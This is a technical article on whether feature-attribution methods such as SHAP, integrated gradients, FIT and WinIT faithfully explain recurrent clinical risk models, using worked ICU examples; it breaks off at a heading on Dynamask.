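# Testing whether feature-importance explanations of time-series models are faithful: risk curves and averaged contributions in clinical prediction

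## Clinical risk models over time and how they are explained

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient will die, deteriorate or need a particular treatment within a stated period. Older models in intensive care, such as the APACHE and SAPS scores, add up points for a fixed set of measurements, mostly from the first 24 hours after admission. Newer ones take in vital signs and laboratory tests hour by hour, usually through a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Such a network can have hundreds of thousands of parameters, and nobody can tell from them why it gave a particular patient a 48% risk. Researchers therefore attach an explanation to the prediction, most often a number, called a contribution, for each measurement at each hour. A contribution is positive if the measurement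 raised the predicted risk and negative if it lowered it. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model uses to make its predictions.

Following the patient over time improves accuracy. Thorsen-Meyer, Nielsen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic and explainable machine learning prediction of mortality in patients*, trained a recurrent network on Danish intensive-care admissions to predict death within 90 days, using one-hour time steps. Its AUROC (the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor) rose from 0.73 at admission to 0.82 after 24 hours and 0.88 at discharge.

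### The input table and the predicted risk

The input for one patient is a table of T time steps by D features, where $x_{t,d}$ is the value of feature d at time t. Hospitals take measurements at irregular intervals, so researchers have to convert them to regular time steps. Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee (2021), in *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality*, used databases with vital signs recorded from once every two hours to 20 times an hour, and laboratory tests recorded once or twice every eight hours. They took the median of each vital sign within each hour and of each laboratory test within each eight-hour block.

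That still leaves empty cells, which are usually handled by forward filling, where the last measured value is repeated until a new measurement arrives. If a nurse draws blood at 6:00 and again at 14:00, an hourly table holds the 6:00 result in every cell in between. Where a patient never had a test, Na Pattalung and colleagues entered −1. *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model* (2025), which describes a recurrent network for hourly mortality prediction, fills gaps in numerical variables mostly by linear interpolation and uses the training-set median for a variable that never appears. Unlike forward filling, interpolation needs the next measurement, which a model at the bedside does not have yet. The network also receives the time since each feature's last measurement and a mask, a second table with 1 where a real measurement exists and 0 where it does not.

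Clinical risk models output a probability p, some only once and others repeatedly as data come in. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (2020), the prediction at time t depends only on rows 1 to t, so each new hour gives a new prediction from a longer table. The 2025 model has versions of both kinds. One uses the first 12 hours of data to predict outcomes such as death by the end of the first day. Another repeatedly predicts death within the next 24 hours throughout the stay.

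In most of these models, the last step before the probability $p$ is a sum on the log-odds scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A probability of 50% has log-odds 0, and a probability of 8% has log-odds −2.44. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so terms can be added without producing a probability above 1, which is why contributions are usually expressed in log-odds too.

Studies in this area often use three public collections of intensive-care records. MIMIC comes from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012, and MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019. The eICU database pools more than 200,000 intensive-care stays from 2014 and 2015 at hospitals across the United States. PhysioNet 2012, which comes from a prediction contest, is much smaller. Its main training set has 4,000 adult stays, with measurements from the first 48 hours and death in hospital as the outcome.

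### One patient's contributions

The table below shows an invented patient over four hours. Each cell gives the measured value and then its contribution in log-odds. The model, also invented, is a plain logistic regression that multiplies each measurement's distance from a reference value (heart rate 80, systolic blood pressure 120, lactate 1.5) by a weight. The weights are several times larger for the last hour than for the earlier ones.

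| Feature | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (per minute) | 90: +0.05 | 96: +0.08 | 104: +0.12 | 110: +0.60 | +0.85 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 132: −0.06 | 126: −0.03 | 110: +0.05 | 90: +0.90 | +0.86 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 1.0: −0.05 | 1.0 (filled): −0.05 | 1.0 (filled): −0.05 | 3.5: +0.80 | +0.65 |
| Sum | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.12 | +2.30 | +2.36 |

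For a patient with every cell at its reference value, this model would predict log-odds of −2.44, or a probability of 8%. The twelve contributions add 2.36, which raises the log-odds to −0.08 and the probability to 48%. Lactate at hour 4 contributes (3.5 − 1.5) × 0.4 = 0.80. The two filled lactate cells also get contributions, although nobody drew blood in those hours.

The same contribution can change the risk by quite different numbers of percentage points. Adding the 0.80 for lactate to the starting point alone raises the risk from 8% to 16%, while adding it after everything else raises the risk from 29% to 48%.

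### Local and global explanations, additive models and post-hoc methods

The table is a local explanation, which covers one prediction for one patient. A global explanation describes the whole model, for example by ranking features by importance or plotting risk against blood pressure. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) popularised building global explanations from local ones by computing local explanations for every patient in a dataset, then plotting or averaging them. The resulting ranking can depend on whether contributions are averaged over hours or patients, and on whether their signs are kept.

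Reading contributions straight off the model was possible here because the model is additive: its log-odds are a constant plus a sum of terms, each depending on one feature only,

$$\text{log-odds} = b + \sum_{d} f_d(x_{1,d}, \dots, x_{T,d}).$$

Logistic regression is the simplest model in which each feature adds its own term to a sum. A recurrent network can have this form too, if each feature has its own channel and the channels are combined only in a final sum. Most recurrent networks instead mix the features at every step, so a falling blood pressure may count for more when the heart rate is high, and no term in the model belongs to blood pressure alone. Contributions then have to come from a post-hoc explanation, a separate method applied to the trained model.

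The word "additive" causes some confusion at this point. What Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call an additive feature attribution method produces an explanation that is a sum,

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_i$ is its contribution and $\phi_0$ is the value with everything absent. The explanation has this form whether or not the model does. A tidy sum of contributions is therefore no sign that the network works by adding.

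### Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients

Much of what follows concerns three post-hoc methods. In the formulas, f is the model's output (here in log-odds), x is the patient's table, and x′ is a table of reference values that stand for "absent".

Occlusion replaces one cell by its reference value, runs the model again and takes the difference:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i).$$

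That takes one extra run of the model per cell. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, argues that every additive attribution method needs a reference, whether or not its users state it. Common choices are zero, the population mean, and values drawn from the training data. The choice can change the contributions considerably. If the reference heart rate in the table above were 100 instead of 80, the contribution at hour 4 would drop from +0.60 to +0.20, even though the model, the patient and the predicted 48% would be unchanged. With occlusion, the differences also need not add up to any particular total, because each run leaves all the other cells in place.

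Shapley values do add up. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together, and Lundberg and Lee gave their use on model predictions the name SHAP. Start with every cell absent. Add the cells one at a time in some order and write down how much the prediction changes at each addition. Then do the same for every possible order and average. With M cells in the set N, and v(S) for the prediction when only the cells in S are known, this comes to

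$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the cells in S come before cell i. The reference is usually a population, so when no cells are known, v is the model's average prediction, called the base value. The contributions then sum to the difference between the patient's prediction and that average. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have this property together with two others. An absent input gets zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every combination. The proof assumes that the meaning of "absent" is already fixed. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected prediction given the known cells, but to make the calculation feasible they offer approximations that treat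 the features as independent. Sarpong and Commey point out that the definition and the approximations agree only when the features are independent, and successive hours of one patient's blood pressure are not.

The other difficulty is computing time. The input of Na Pattalung and colleagues has 7 vital signs at each of 48 hours and 16 laboratory tests in each of 6 blocks, or 432 cells, which have about 10^130 subsets. Software therefore samples subsets or uses shortcuts specific to a type of model. Even so, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, estimated that one sampling version would need 300 hours to explain the 137,778 cases in their MIMIC-IV mortality task.

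Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoid the subsets. The method needs a model with gradients, as neural networks have; a gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. It moves the whole table in a straight line from the reference x′ to the patient's actual values x, and adds up the gradient for each cell along the way:

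$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a modest number of steps, 50 in the study by Fan and colleagues. The contributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. For images, the 2017 paper suggests a black picture as the reference, but a patient has no obvious equivalent. The 2025 mortality model subtracts each continuous variable's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and uses a table of zeros as the reference, so zero is the average value. This is sensible for blood pressure, but for a categorical variable encoded as a single one among zeros, the all-zero reference matches no real patient because every patient belongs to some category.

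On the logistic regression above, all three methods give the same table if they use the same reference values. Their results differ once features interact. Suppose a model contains the term $1.2\,u\,v^2$, where u measures how far blood pressure has fallen and v how far heart rate has risen, both scaled to 0 at the reference and 1 for this patient. The term adds 1.2 to the log-odds. Occlusion gives 1.2 to each feature, because removing either one removes the whole term, so the contributions add up to 2.4, twice the term's effect. Shapley values give 0.6 to each. Integrated gradients give 0.4 to blood pressure and 0.8 to heart rate, because heart rate is squared in the term. All three calculations are correct, but each method defines a feature's contribution differently, and a clinician who sees only the resulting colours cannot tell which definition was used.

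### What a clinician sees

Na Pattalung and colleagues used SHAP to build their display. Their network predicts death in intensive care from a 48-hour window, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.91 on MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU. The display shows a single patient's vital signs and laboratory tests over those 48 hours, with values that raised the predicted risk in red and values that lowered it in blue. In their first example, the predicted probability of death is 0.86. Bilirubin, blood urea nitrogen, white cell count and a clotting time rise about forty hours before death, and glucose rises sixteen hours before. In the last four hours, heart rate rises while oxygen saturation and blood pressure fall. The display is meant to let staff see at a glance which measurements contributed to the 0.86, and when.

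The window in this example ends at the patient's time of death, which clinicians could not have known in advance. The researchers also ran a version with an eight-hour window that slides along the stay, which is closer to how a ward would use such a tool.

They also averaged SHAP values over the test patients to rank the features. Platelet count, blood urea nitrogen and glucose ranked highest among the laboratory tests in all three databases, and creatinine ranked near the bottom. Yet in their second example patient, the model identified a large rise in creatinine. Respiratory rate ranked first among the vital signs in eICU but second to last in both versions of MIMIC.

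*Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model* shows three panels on a common time axis: predicted risk on top, integrated-gradients contributions of 20 features in the middle, and the features' values at the bottom. The paper suggests looking for strong colours in the middle panel and then checking the values below. In the patient shown, norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, has high contributions while the risk is high. Doctors give the drug to help patients, and the paper warns that its contribution reflects how ill the recipients are and cannot guide treatment. Na Pattalung and colleagues are less careful and describe SHAP as giving a "causal explanation" of the network's decisions.

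Their main argument for trusting the contributions is that the top-ranked features agree with earlier clinical studies, in which low platelets and high urea nitrogen were associated with higher mortality. This agreement makes the explanations plausible to a clinician. The closest they come to checking the models is a comparison in which networks given only vital signs predicted better than networks given only laboratory tests, which fits the larger contributions of the vital signs. But those networks were trained separately, so the comparison does not show whether the network being explained used the cells that are red in the diagram.

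## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Na Pattalung and colleagues found that their top-ranked features agreed with earlier clinical studies. That agreement could reflect what their network does, or just what anyone would expect of dying patients. In research on language models, Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They criticize many papers for conflating the two, and give Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper as an example.

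"Reasoning process" is a vague phrase for a network that multiplies and adds numbers, but contributions allow a more exact definition. A model uses a cell of the input table if changing that cell, with the others held fixed, can change the output. A contribution of +0.80 for lactate at hour 4 then means that this measurement raised the model's log-odds by 0.80 compared with the reference value of 1.5. Such a claim about the model can have the wrong cell, direction or size, and an explanation is faithful to the degree that it avoids these errors. Faithfulness does not depend on the patient's actual outcome or on the reader. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out that plausibility, by contrast, varies with the user's knowledge and biases.

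Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against sorting explanation methods into faithful and unfaithful ones. An explanation is simpler than the model, so a critic can always find inputs for which it misrepresents the model. They prefer to assess how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input.

### A model that counts lactate tests

Suppose a network receives a lactate value each hour, along with a mask that marks whether the value was actually measured. The network does not use the value, but adds 0.4 to the log-odds for every lactate test in the last four hours. The ward's display has only one row for lactate, so the software adds the mask's contributions to the value's and colours the measured value by the total. For a patient with three tests in that period, the latest reading 3.5, the display shows a bright red 3.5 with +1.2 next to it.

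The explanation is plausible to most clinicians because high lactate is a familiar sign of shock. But it is unfaithful, because the predicted risk would be the same if the laboratory had reported 1.0 all three times, and the log-odds would be 0.8 lower if nobody had ordered the second and third tests.

The model may still predict well, because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' health scale, who are severely ill, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. So an accurate model can have an unfaithful explanation. An explanation can also be faithful to a poor model. If someone flipped the sign of the lactate weight in a logistic regression, its predictions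 would get worse, but contributions computed from the new weights would describe it perfectly.

Language models show the same gap between accuracy and faithfulness. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined the medical concepts that these models cited to explain their answers to clinical questions. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms had driven the answer. The highest share for any category was 31.8%, for anatomical terms.

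Stability means that similar patients get similar explanations. A program that prints the same ranking for every patient is perfectly stable, and it doesn't need the model. Researchers still use instability as evidence against an explanation. They assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, which Jacovi and Goldberg list among the unproven assumptions behind existing tests. A decision tree can violate this assumption. For example, it might use creatinine for patients aged 65 and over and platelets for younger patients. Two patients aged 64 and 65 with the same laboratory results could then get the same risk, but a faithful explanation would have to differ between them.

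An explanation can also be true about the disease without being faithful to the model. High lactate is associated with a higher risk of death, so the red 3.5 is medically correct even though it misrepresents the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

An explanation can also be faithful and medically wrong. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used data on 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict ten-year survival. Clinicians expect that, all else equal, survival never improves as cancer stage increases. A small neural network and a boosted-tree model both broke this rule, and their curves of predicted survival by stage differed greatly even though they had learned from the same data.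 An accurate plot of either curve is faithful because it shows how that model's predictions change with stage, even though the relationship is medically wrong.

### "It matches medical knowledge, so it is faithful"

Comparison with medical knowledge is the usual check in this field. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cite a review of 213 cardiac studies, almost half of which did not evaluate their explanations at all. Most of the others compared them with the literature. Spelled out, the argument behind this practice goes roughly as follows:

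1. The explanation ranks certain features highest.
2. Medical research has found that these features predict the outcome.
3. The model predicts the outcome well.
4. A model that predicts well must use the features that predict the outcome.
5. So the model uses the features that the explanation ranks highest.
6. An explanation that ranks highest the features the model uses is faithful.
7. So the explanation is faithful.

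The first three steps are often true. Step 4 is false because hospital data contain many stand-ins, such as the number of tests standing in for the test result. Vallon and colleagues forced a boosted-tree model to follow clinicians' expectations, and it predicted about as well as the unforced version while treating some features differently. Good performance therefore does not show which version is in use. Step 6 is also too generous, because an explanation can name the right features and still get their signs, sizes or hours wrong.

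A match with clinicians' expectations is some evidence that an explanation is faithful, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often unfaithful explanations match too. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that clinicians find 90% of faithful explanations and 75% of unfaithful ones convincing. Someone who was 50% confident that an explanation was faithful should then be about 55% confident after a match. I don't think the 75% is far-fetched.

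Integrated gradients multiplies a cell's average gradient by the cell's distance from its reference value, so very abnormal values tend to get large contributions in many different models. Clinicians also look for abnormal values.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people, including experts, cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. They imagine a text classifier whose "explanation" highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by learning when to trust the model, even though the highlights do not show how it reached its predictions.

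### Fifteen clinicians and a SHAP display

Haas and colleagues showed three kinds of explanation to twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. All three explained the same prediction for one patient. The prediction came from a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that estimates the risk of acute worsening of heart failure from seven laboratory values. Twelve of the fifteen participants ranked the SHAP bar chart first. They liked the bars and colours, and ten said the chart agreed with their own clinical judgement. One cardiologist said of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Eleven made favourable comments about trust, while seven were unsure what a SHAP value was.

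The study carefully measured what clinicians thought of the displays, but it did not test whether NT-proBNP mattered as much to the random forest as the bar suggested. Some of the agreement was to be expected, because two senior cardiologists had checked the patient case and the explanations for clinical plausibility before the interviews. Haas and colleagues cite earlier work warning that SHAP can give a false sense of understanding and reinforce confirmation bias.

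Plausibility checks are still useful, mainly when they fail. If a display shows risk falling as lactate rises, either something is wrong with the data, the model or the explanation, or the relationship is real and new to clinicians. Vallon and colleagues found their faulty survival curves this way, by asking clinicians which curves should only rise or only fall and comparing the answers with the models. They also showed clinicians how the forced and unforced models reached their predictions for individual patients. The differences were easier to see when the two models were further apart, so such a check will probably miss small faults. It can also reveal a fault in the model only if the explanation is faithful. The display with the red 3.5 would hide the model's fault from every clinician who looked at it.

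Plausibility scores can also help compare explanation methods. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) measures how well the parts of an electrocardiogram highlighted by each method overlap with the regions named in diagnostic guidelines. It applies every method to the same model, so differences in overlap come from the methods, and it explicitly makes no claim about faithfulness.

### Why completeness is not enough

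Contributions can add up exactly to the prediction and still be wrong. Completeness gives only one equation, and a table with twelve cells has twelve unknowns. The contributions for the invented patient with a 48% risk summed to +2.36. Giving each of the twelve cells +0.197 produces the same total, and so does giving all 2.36 to the heart rate at hour 1. In that logistic regression, returning the last lactate value to its reference lowers the log-odds by 0.80, not by the 0.197 that the even split implies.

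Two decompositions can also differ without either being false if they use different references. Sarpong and Commey take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients give ½ to each input. With (1, 0) as the reference, they give 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ changes between the reference and the point. The output is 0 at both references, so each pair correctly sums to the change in output, which is 1.

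A contribution can be faithful even if the contributions together don't add up to the total effect. Occlusion can produce contributions that add up to twice the effect of an interaction, but each one still correctly gives the change from removing that input alone.

### Ways of measuring faithfulness

Nobody has a list of the true contributions for a trained network, so researchers measure consequences that a faithful explanation ought to have. Sarpong and Commey's survey collects several such measures and calls them inequivalent. The main ones are these:

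| Measure | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the top-ranked inputs and records the change in the prediction | The model may be reacting to an unrealistic input |
| Sufficiency | Keeps only the top-ranked inputs and records the change | The same, with most of the input missing |
| Completeness | Compares the sum of the contributions with f(x) − f(x′) | SHAP and integrated gradients pass by construction |
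| Infidelity | Alters inputs and compares the change the contributions imply with the actual change | The result depends on the kind of alteration |
| Retraining | Removes the top-ranked inputs from the data, trains a new model and records the loss of accuracy | The new model may find a substitute for an input the old one used |
| Model randomisation | Replaces the model's weights with random ones and checks that the explanation changes | Passing is necessary but not sufficient |

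The survey also lists "causal faithfulness" and credits it to Jacovi and Goldberg, but their paper offers a distinction and some guidelines rather than such a measure.

Infidelity is closest to the definition at the start of this section. For a set S of cells that the researcher returns to their reference values, it is

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - \bigl[f(x) - f(x \text{ with } S \text{ at reference})\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

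For the logistic regression, the original twelve contributions score 0 whichever sets the researcher picks. The even split scores 0.115 if S is one random cell at a time, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.34 in log-odds. It scores 0 if S is always the whole table, because the test is then the same as the completeness check.

Which explanation appears more faithful also depends on how much the test changes the input. Sarpong and Commey use the function $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises steeply and then flattens. Suppose x is lactate, scaled to 0 at the reference and 1 for the patient. Returning lactate all the way to the reference lowers the output by 0.993, which is the contribution integrated gradients give. Moving it a tenth of the way lowers the output by only 0.004, while a tenth of the contribution is 0.099. The plain gradient at the patient's value is 0.034, which predicts a drop of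 0.003 for the small change, close to the actual drop, but only 0.034 for the full change. The gradient would therefore do better in a test with small random noise, and integrated gradients would do better in a test with full removal.

An explanation can also be more accurate about the size of a feature's effect than about its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. In the linear version of the experiment, the correlation was 0.256 for importance and −0.054, close to zero, for direction. Red and blue cells on a ward display depend on direction, so a good score for importance alone would not justify the colours.

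Whichever measure of faithfulness researchers choose, they should keep it separate from plausibility. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) do this for intensive-care models on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. They score faithfulness by comprehensiveness, and plausibility by whether the top-ranked cells coincide with severe values on SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. The SOFA target doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so a program that highlighted severe values without running the model would score very well on plausibility.

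### Single explanations and summaries

A method's faithfulness score is usually an average over many test patients, so the explanation for any one patient may be much less faithful than the score suggests. The score also does not measure whether an average of the contributions is faithful, because that average describes the model's behaviour across a group.

Suppose lactate contributes +2.0 for 5 patients in 100 and nothing for the rest, while temperature contributes +0.1 for all 100. Both contributions average +0.1. Even if every individual explanation is exact, a reader would be wrong to conclude from these averages that the model uses the two features in the same way. The summary is faithful to each feature's average effect but not to how the model treats patients. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to state whether contributions are local or aggregated,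 and whether they are signed or absolute.

Averaging can also cancel random errors. If each patient's contribution is off by about 0.5 in a random direction, the average over 10,000 patients is off by only about 0.005, so it is much more faithful than the individual explanations. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, however. If a display attributes the effect of ordering a lactate test to the lactate value, it will do so for every patient, and the average will contain the same mistake.

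Faithfulness needs testing even for additive models, whose contributions come directly from the model's terms. Haas and colleagues recommend models that are interpretable by design because their explanations are generally more faithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg regard that as a claim to test like any other. The network that counted lactate tests was additive, and its display was still wrong. A univariate risk curve also assumes that patients with the same value of a feature get roughly the same contribution from it. This assumption may not hold for a network that also uses the feature's earlier values.

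## What a contribution at one time step says

A display that puts +0.80 next to lactate at 10:00 doesn't show which value stands in for "no lactate result", which hour's prediction the software is explaining, or whether it is explaining the level of the risk or a recent change. The number depends on all three, even in a model with two inputs.

Suppose a model's output is the rise in lactate over the last hour,

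$$f = x_t - x_{t-1},$$

and a patient's lactate is 2 mmol/L at 9:00 and 4 at 10:00, so the output at 10:00 is 2. With a reference value of 0, the 9:00 cell contributes −2 and the 10:00 cell +4. With a reference value of 2, they contribute 0 and +2. Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give these numbers. Both pairs sum to 2, since the output is 0 whenever both cells hold the same reference value.

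Both pairs are correct. The first compares the patient with someone whose lactate was 0 at both hours, and the second with someone whose lactate stayed at 2. A clinician who sees a blue −2 at 9:00 will probably conclude that the 9:00 result was reassuring, but it was reassuring only compared with a lactate of 0, which no living patient has.

A cell's contribution also depends on the prediction time. Suppose nobody repeats the test by 11:00, so forward filling copies the 4 into the 11:00 cell and the output drops to 0. With a reference value of 0, the 10:00 cell contributed +4 to the 10:00 prediction but contributes −4 to the 11:00 prediction, and the filled cell contributes +4. On a display that refreshes every hour, the 10:00 lactate would turn from red to blue although the result is the same. The blood test itself made no difference to the 11:00 prediction, because without it forward filling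 would have put 2 in both cells and the output would also have been 0.

### A high risk and a rising risk

Many hospital patients are at high risk all day, and repeated alerts about them wear staff out. An alert is more useful when the risk has just gone up, and the doctor needs to know what has changed since the last visit. A heart rate that has been high for two days may contribute heavily to a 60% risk without explaining why the risk has risen from 30% since this morning.

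*Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) adapted several explanation methods to this question. The most successful one, temporal integrated gradients, uses a different reference from the ordinary version. The reference table matches the patient's up to the doctor's last visit. After the visit, it keeps the time of each test but replaces the result with the last one for the same test from before the visit. If a patient's temperature was 99°F at noon, 100.1 at 1:00, 100.2 at 2:00 and 100.9 at 3:00, and the doctor came at 1:30, the reference is 99, 100.1, 100.1, 100.1. In the lactate example, with a visit just after 9:00, the reference is 2 and 2, and the contributions are 0 and +2.

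These contributions sum to the difference between the current prediction and the one the model would make now if every new result had repeated the old one, which need not equal the rise in risk. The passage of time and the fact that new tests were ordered can also raise the risk, but the contributions leave them out because both are the same in the patient's table and in the reference. For example, the risk predicted by the network in the previous section that counted lactate tests could rise from 20% to 40% after a few new tests, and temporal integrated gradients would give every lactate value a contribution of 0. Those zeros would be faithful to how the network treats the values, but they would not explain the alert to the doctor.

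In a cruder method, Hardt and colleagues fed their network one result at a time and credited each change in the prediction, $p_t - p_{t-1}$, to the result that had just arrived. The credits sum exactly to the whole rise and never change afterwards. They were also noisy, so the researchers trained the network with a penalty on large jumps in risk. The model they explained was therefore somewhat different from one trained without the penalty.

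The comparison used predictions of in-hospital death on MIMIC-III. An alert went off if, by hour 24 after admission, a patient's predicted risk had reached at least 20% and at least 1.5 times its value at hour 12. One intensive-care doctor and two medical students jointly rated 40 alerts. They judged 57% of the three results that temporal integrated gradients ranked highest for each alert to be signs of deterioration, compared with 31% for plain gradients and 24% for random picks. Odds ratios, which measure how strongly a range of values is associated with death in the whole dataset, reached 52%, and their confidence interval overlaps almost completely with that of temporal integrated gradients.

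In one patient, temporal integrated gradients highlighted a diastolic blood pressure of 55, which would not be alarming on its own, but the patient's pressure had been 72 for hours. The raters found this explanation convincing, but their ratings measure plausibility. Hardt and colleagues warn that the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts, because the alerts came from a different model than the ones that produced the explanations.

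Their second task comes closer to a faithfulness test. The model had to detect acute kidney injury, which the researchers had defined by creatinine and urine volume, so they counted an explanation as correct if it ranked either measurement first. Temporal integrated gradients was correct in 55% of cases, plain gradients in 52% and random guessing in 10%. However, the network could have learned to use urea as a stand-in for creatinine, in which case an explanation that ranked urea first would be faithful but counted as wrong.

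### FIT and its generator

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, also start from changes in the prediction, but their method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), scores the size of a change without its direction. It needs a generator, a second network that learns from the data to draw realistic values for the next hour given the past. To score lactate at 10:00, the software goes through these steps:

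1. It runs the model on the data up to 9:00 and again on the data up to 10:00.
2. It measures how far apart the two predictions are.
3. It keeps the real 10:00 lactate, draws all the other 10:00 values from the generator, runs the model, and averages the predictions over many draws.
4. It measures how far this average still is from the full 10:00 prediction.
5. It subtracts the second distance from the first.

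With S for the feature being scored and $X_{0:t}$ for all data up to time t, the score is

$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{0:t-1})\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{0:t-1},x_{S,t})\bigr).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a risk p compared with a risk q, it is $p\ln(p/q) + (1-p)\ln((1-p)/(1-q))$.

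Suppose the risk was 20% at 9:00 and is 50% at 10:00, a divergence of 0.223. If the model predicts 40% when it has the real lactate and generated values for everything else, a divergence of 0.020 remains, and lactate scores 0.203. If the model predicts 15% when only the heart rate is real, the remaining divergence is 0.337, and heart rate scores −0.114. The negative score means that heart rate alone moves the prediction further from 50%, not that a higher heart rate lowers risk in general. If the risk had instead fallen from 50% to 20% and lactate explained most of the fall, lactate would still have a positive score. A ward display therefore cannot use the sign of a FIT score to choose red or blue.

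FIT also cannot explain a steady risk. If the prediction is 90% at both hours, the first divergence is 0, so no feature can score above 0, however much it contributes to the 90%.

A feature can get a positive score even when the model does not use it. Suppose the model uses systolic but not mean blood pressure. Given the real mean pressure, the generator will draw a realistic systolic pressure, which will move the prediction close to the full one and make mean pressure look important. The score is reasonable for identifying the single measurement from which a doctor could have learned most about the new prediction, but it is wrong as a claim about which cells the model uses.

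On MIMIC-III, Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scoring observations from each patient's record, replacing them with earlier values. The AUROC of a mortality model fell by 0.133 when FIT scored the observations and by 0.095 when the next best method did. For a second model, which predicted ventilation and the use of drugs that raise blood pressure, FIT did worse than several older methods, with a drop of 0.050 compared with 0.072 for a gradient version of SHAP.

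### Delayed effects: WinIT

FIT scores a new observation only by its effect on the prediction at the same hour. If lactate at 10:00 raises the predicted risk at 13:00, FIT's score leaves out that effect. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to later predictions with WinIT, in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*.

Removing just the 10:00 lactate would not be enough, because the 11:00 and 12:00 values reveal much of the same information. WinIT therefore compares two longer removals. Let $i(S)_a^b$ be the change in the prediction at time b when generated values replace feature S from time a through b. The importance of the value at a for the prediction at b is

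$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b,$$

or simply $i(S)_a^a$ if a and b are the same hour. Say that removing lactate from 10:00 to 12:00 changes the 12:00 risk by 20 percentage points, and removing it from 11:00 to 12:00 changes it by 5. The 10:00 lactate then accounts for 15 points of the 12:00 prediction. WinIT averages such scores over a window of later predictions, so the final number for 10:00 covers several hours of output.

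In simulated data where the label changed some time after a spike in one feature, WinIT ranked the spikes almost perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.996 out of 1, while FIT scored 0.002. Leung and colleagues also found that comparisons on real data depend heavily on how the researcher replaces the removed values.

WinIT can still miss a direct effect. Suppose the difference model receives measured lactate results of 2, 4 and 5 at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, and the generator always guesses the last known value. The output at 11:00 is 5 − 4 = 1. Removing the last two results gives 2 − 2 = 0, and removing only the last gives 4 − 4 = 0. Both removals change the output by 1, so the 10:00 result scores 0 for the 11:00 prediction. But if nobody had taken the 10:00 test, forward filling would have put a 2 there, and the output would have been 5 − 2 = 3 instead of 1.

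### Learning a mask: Dynamask

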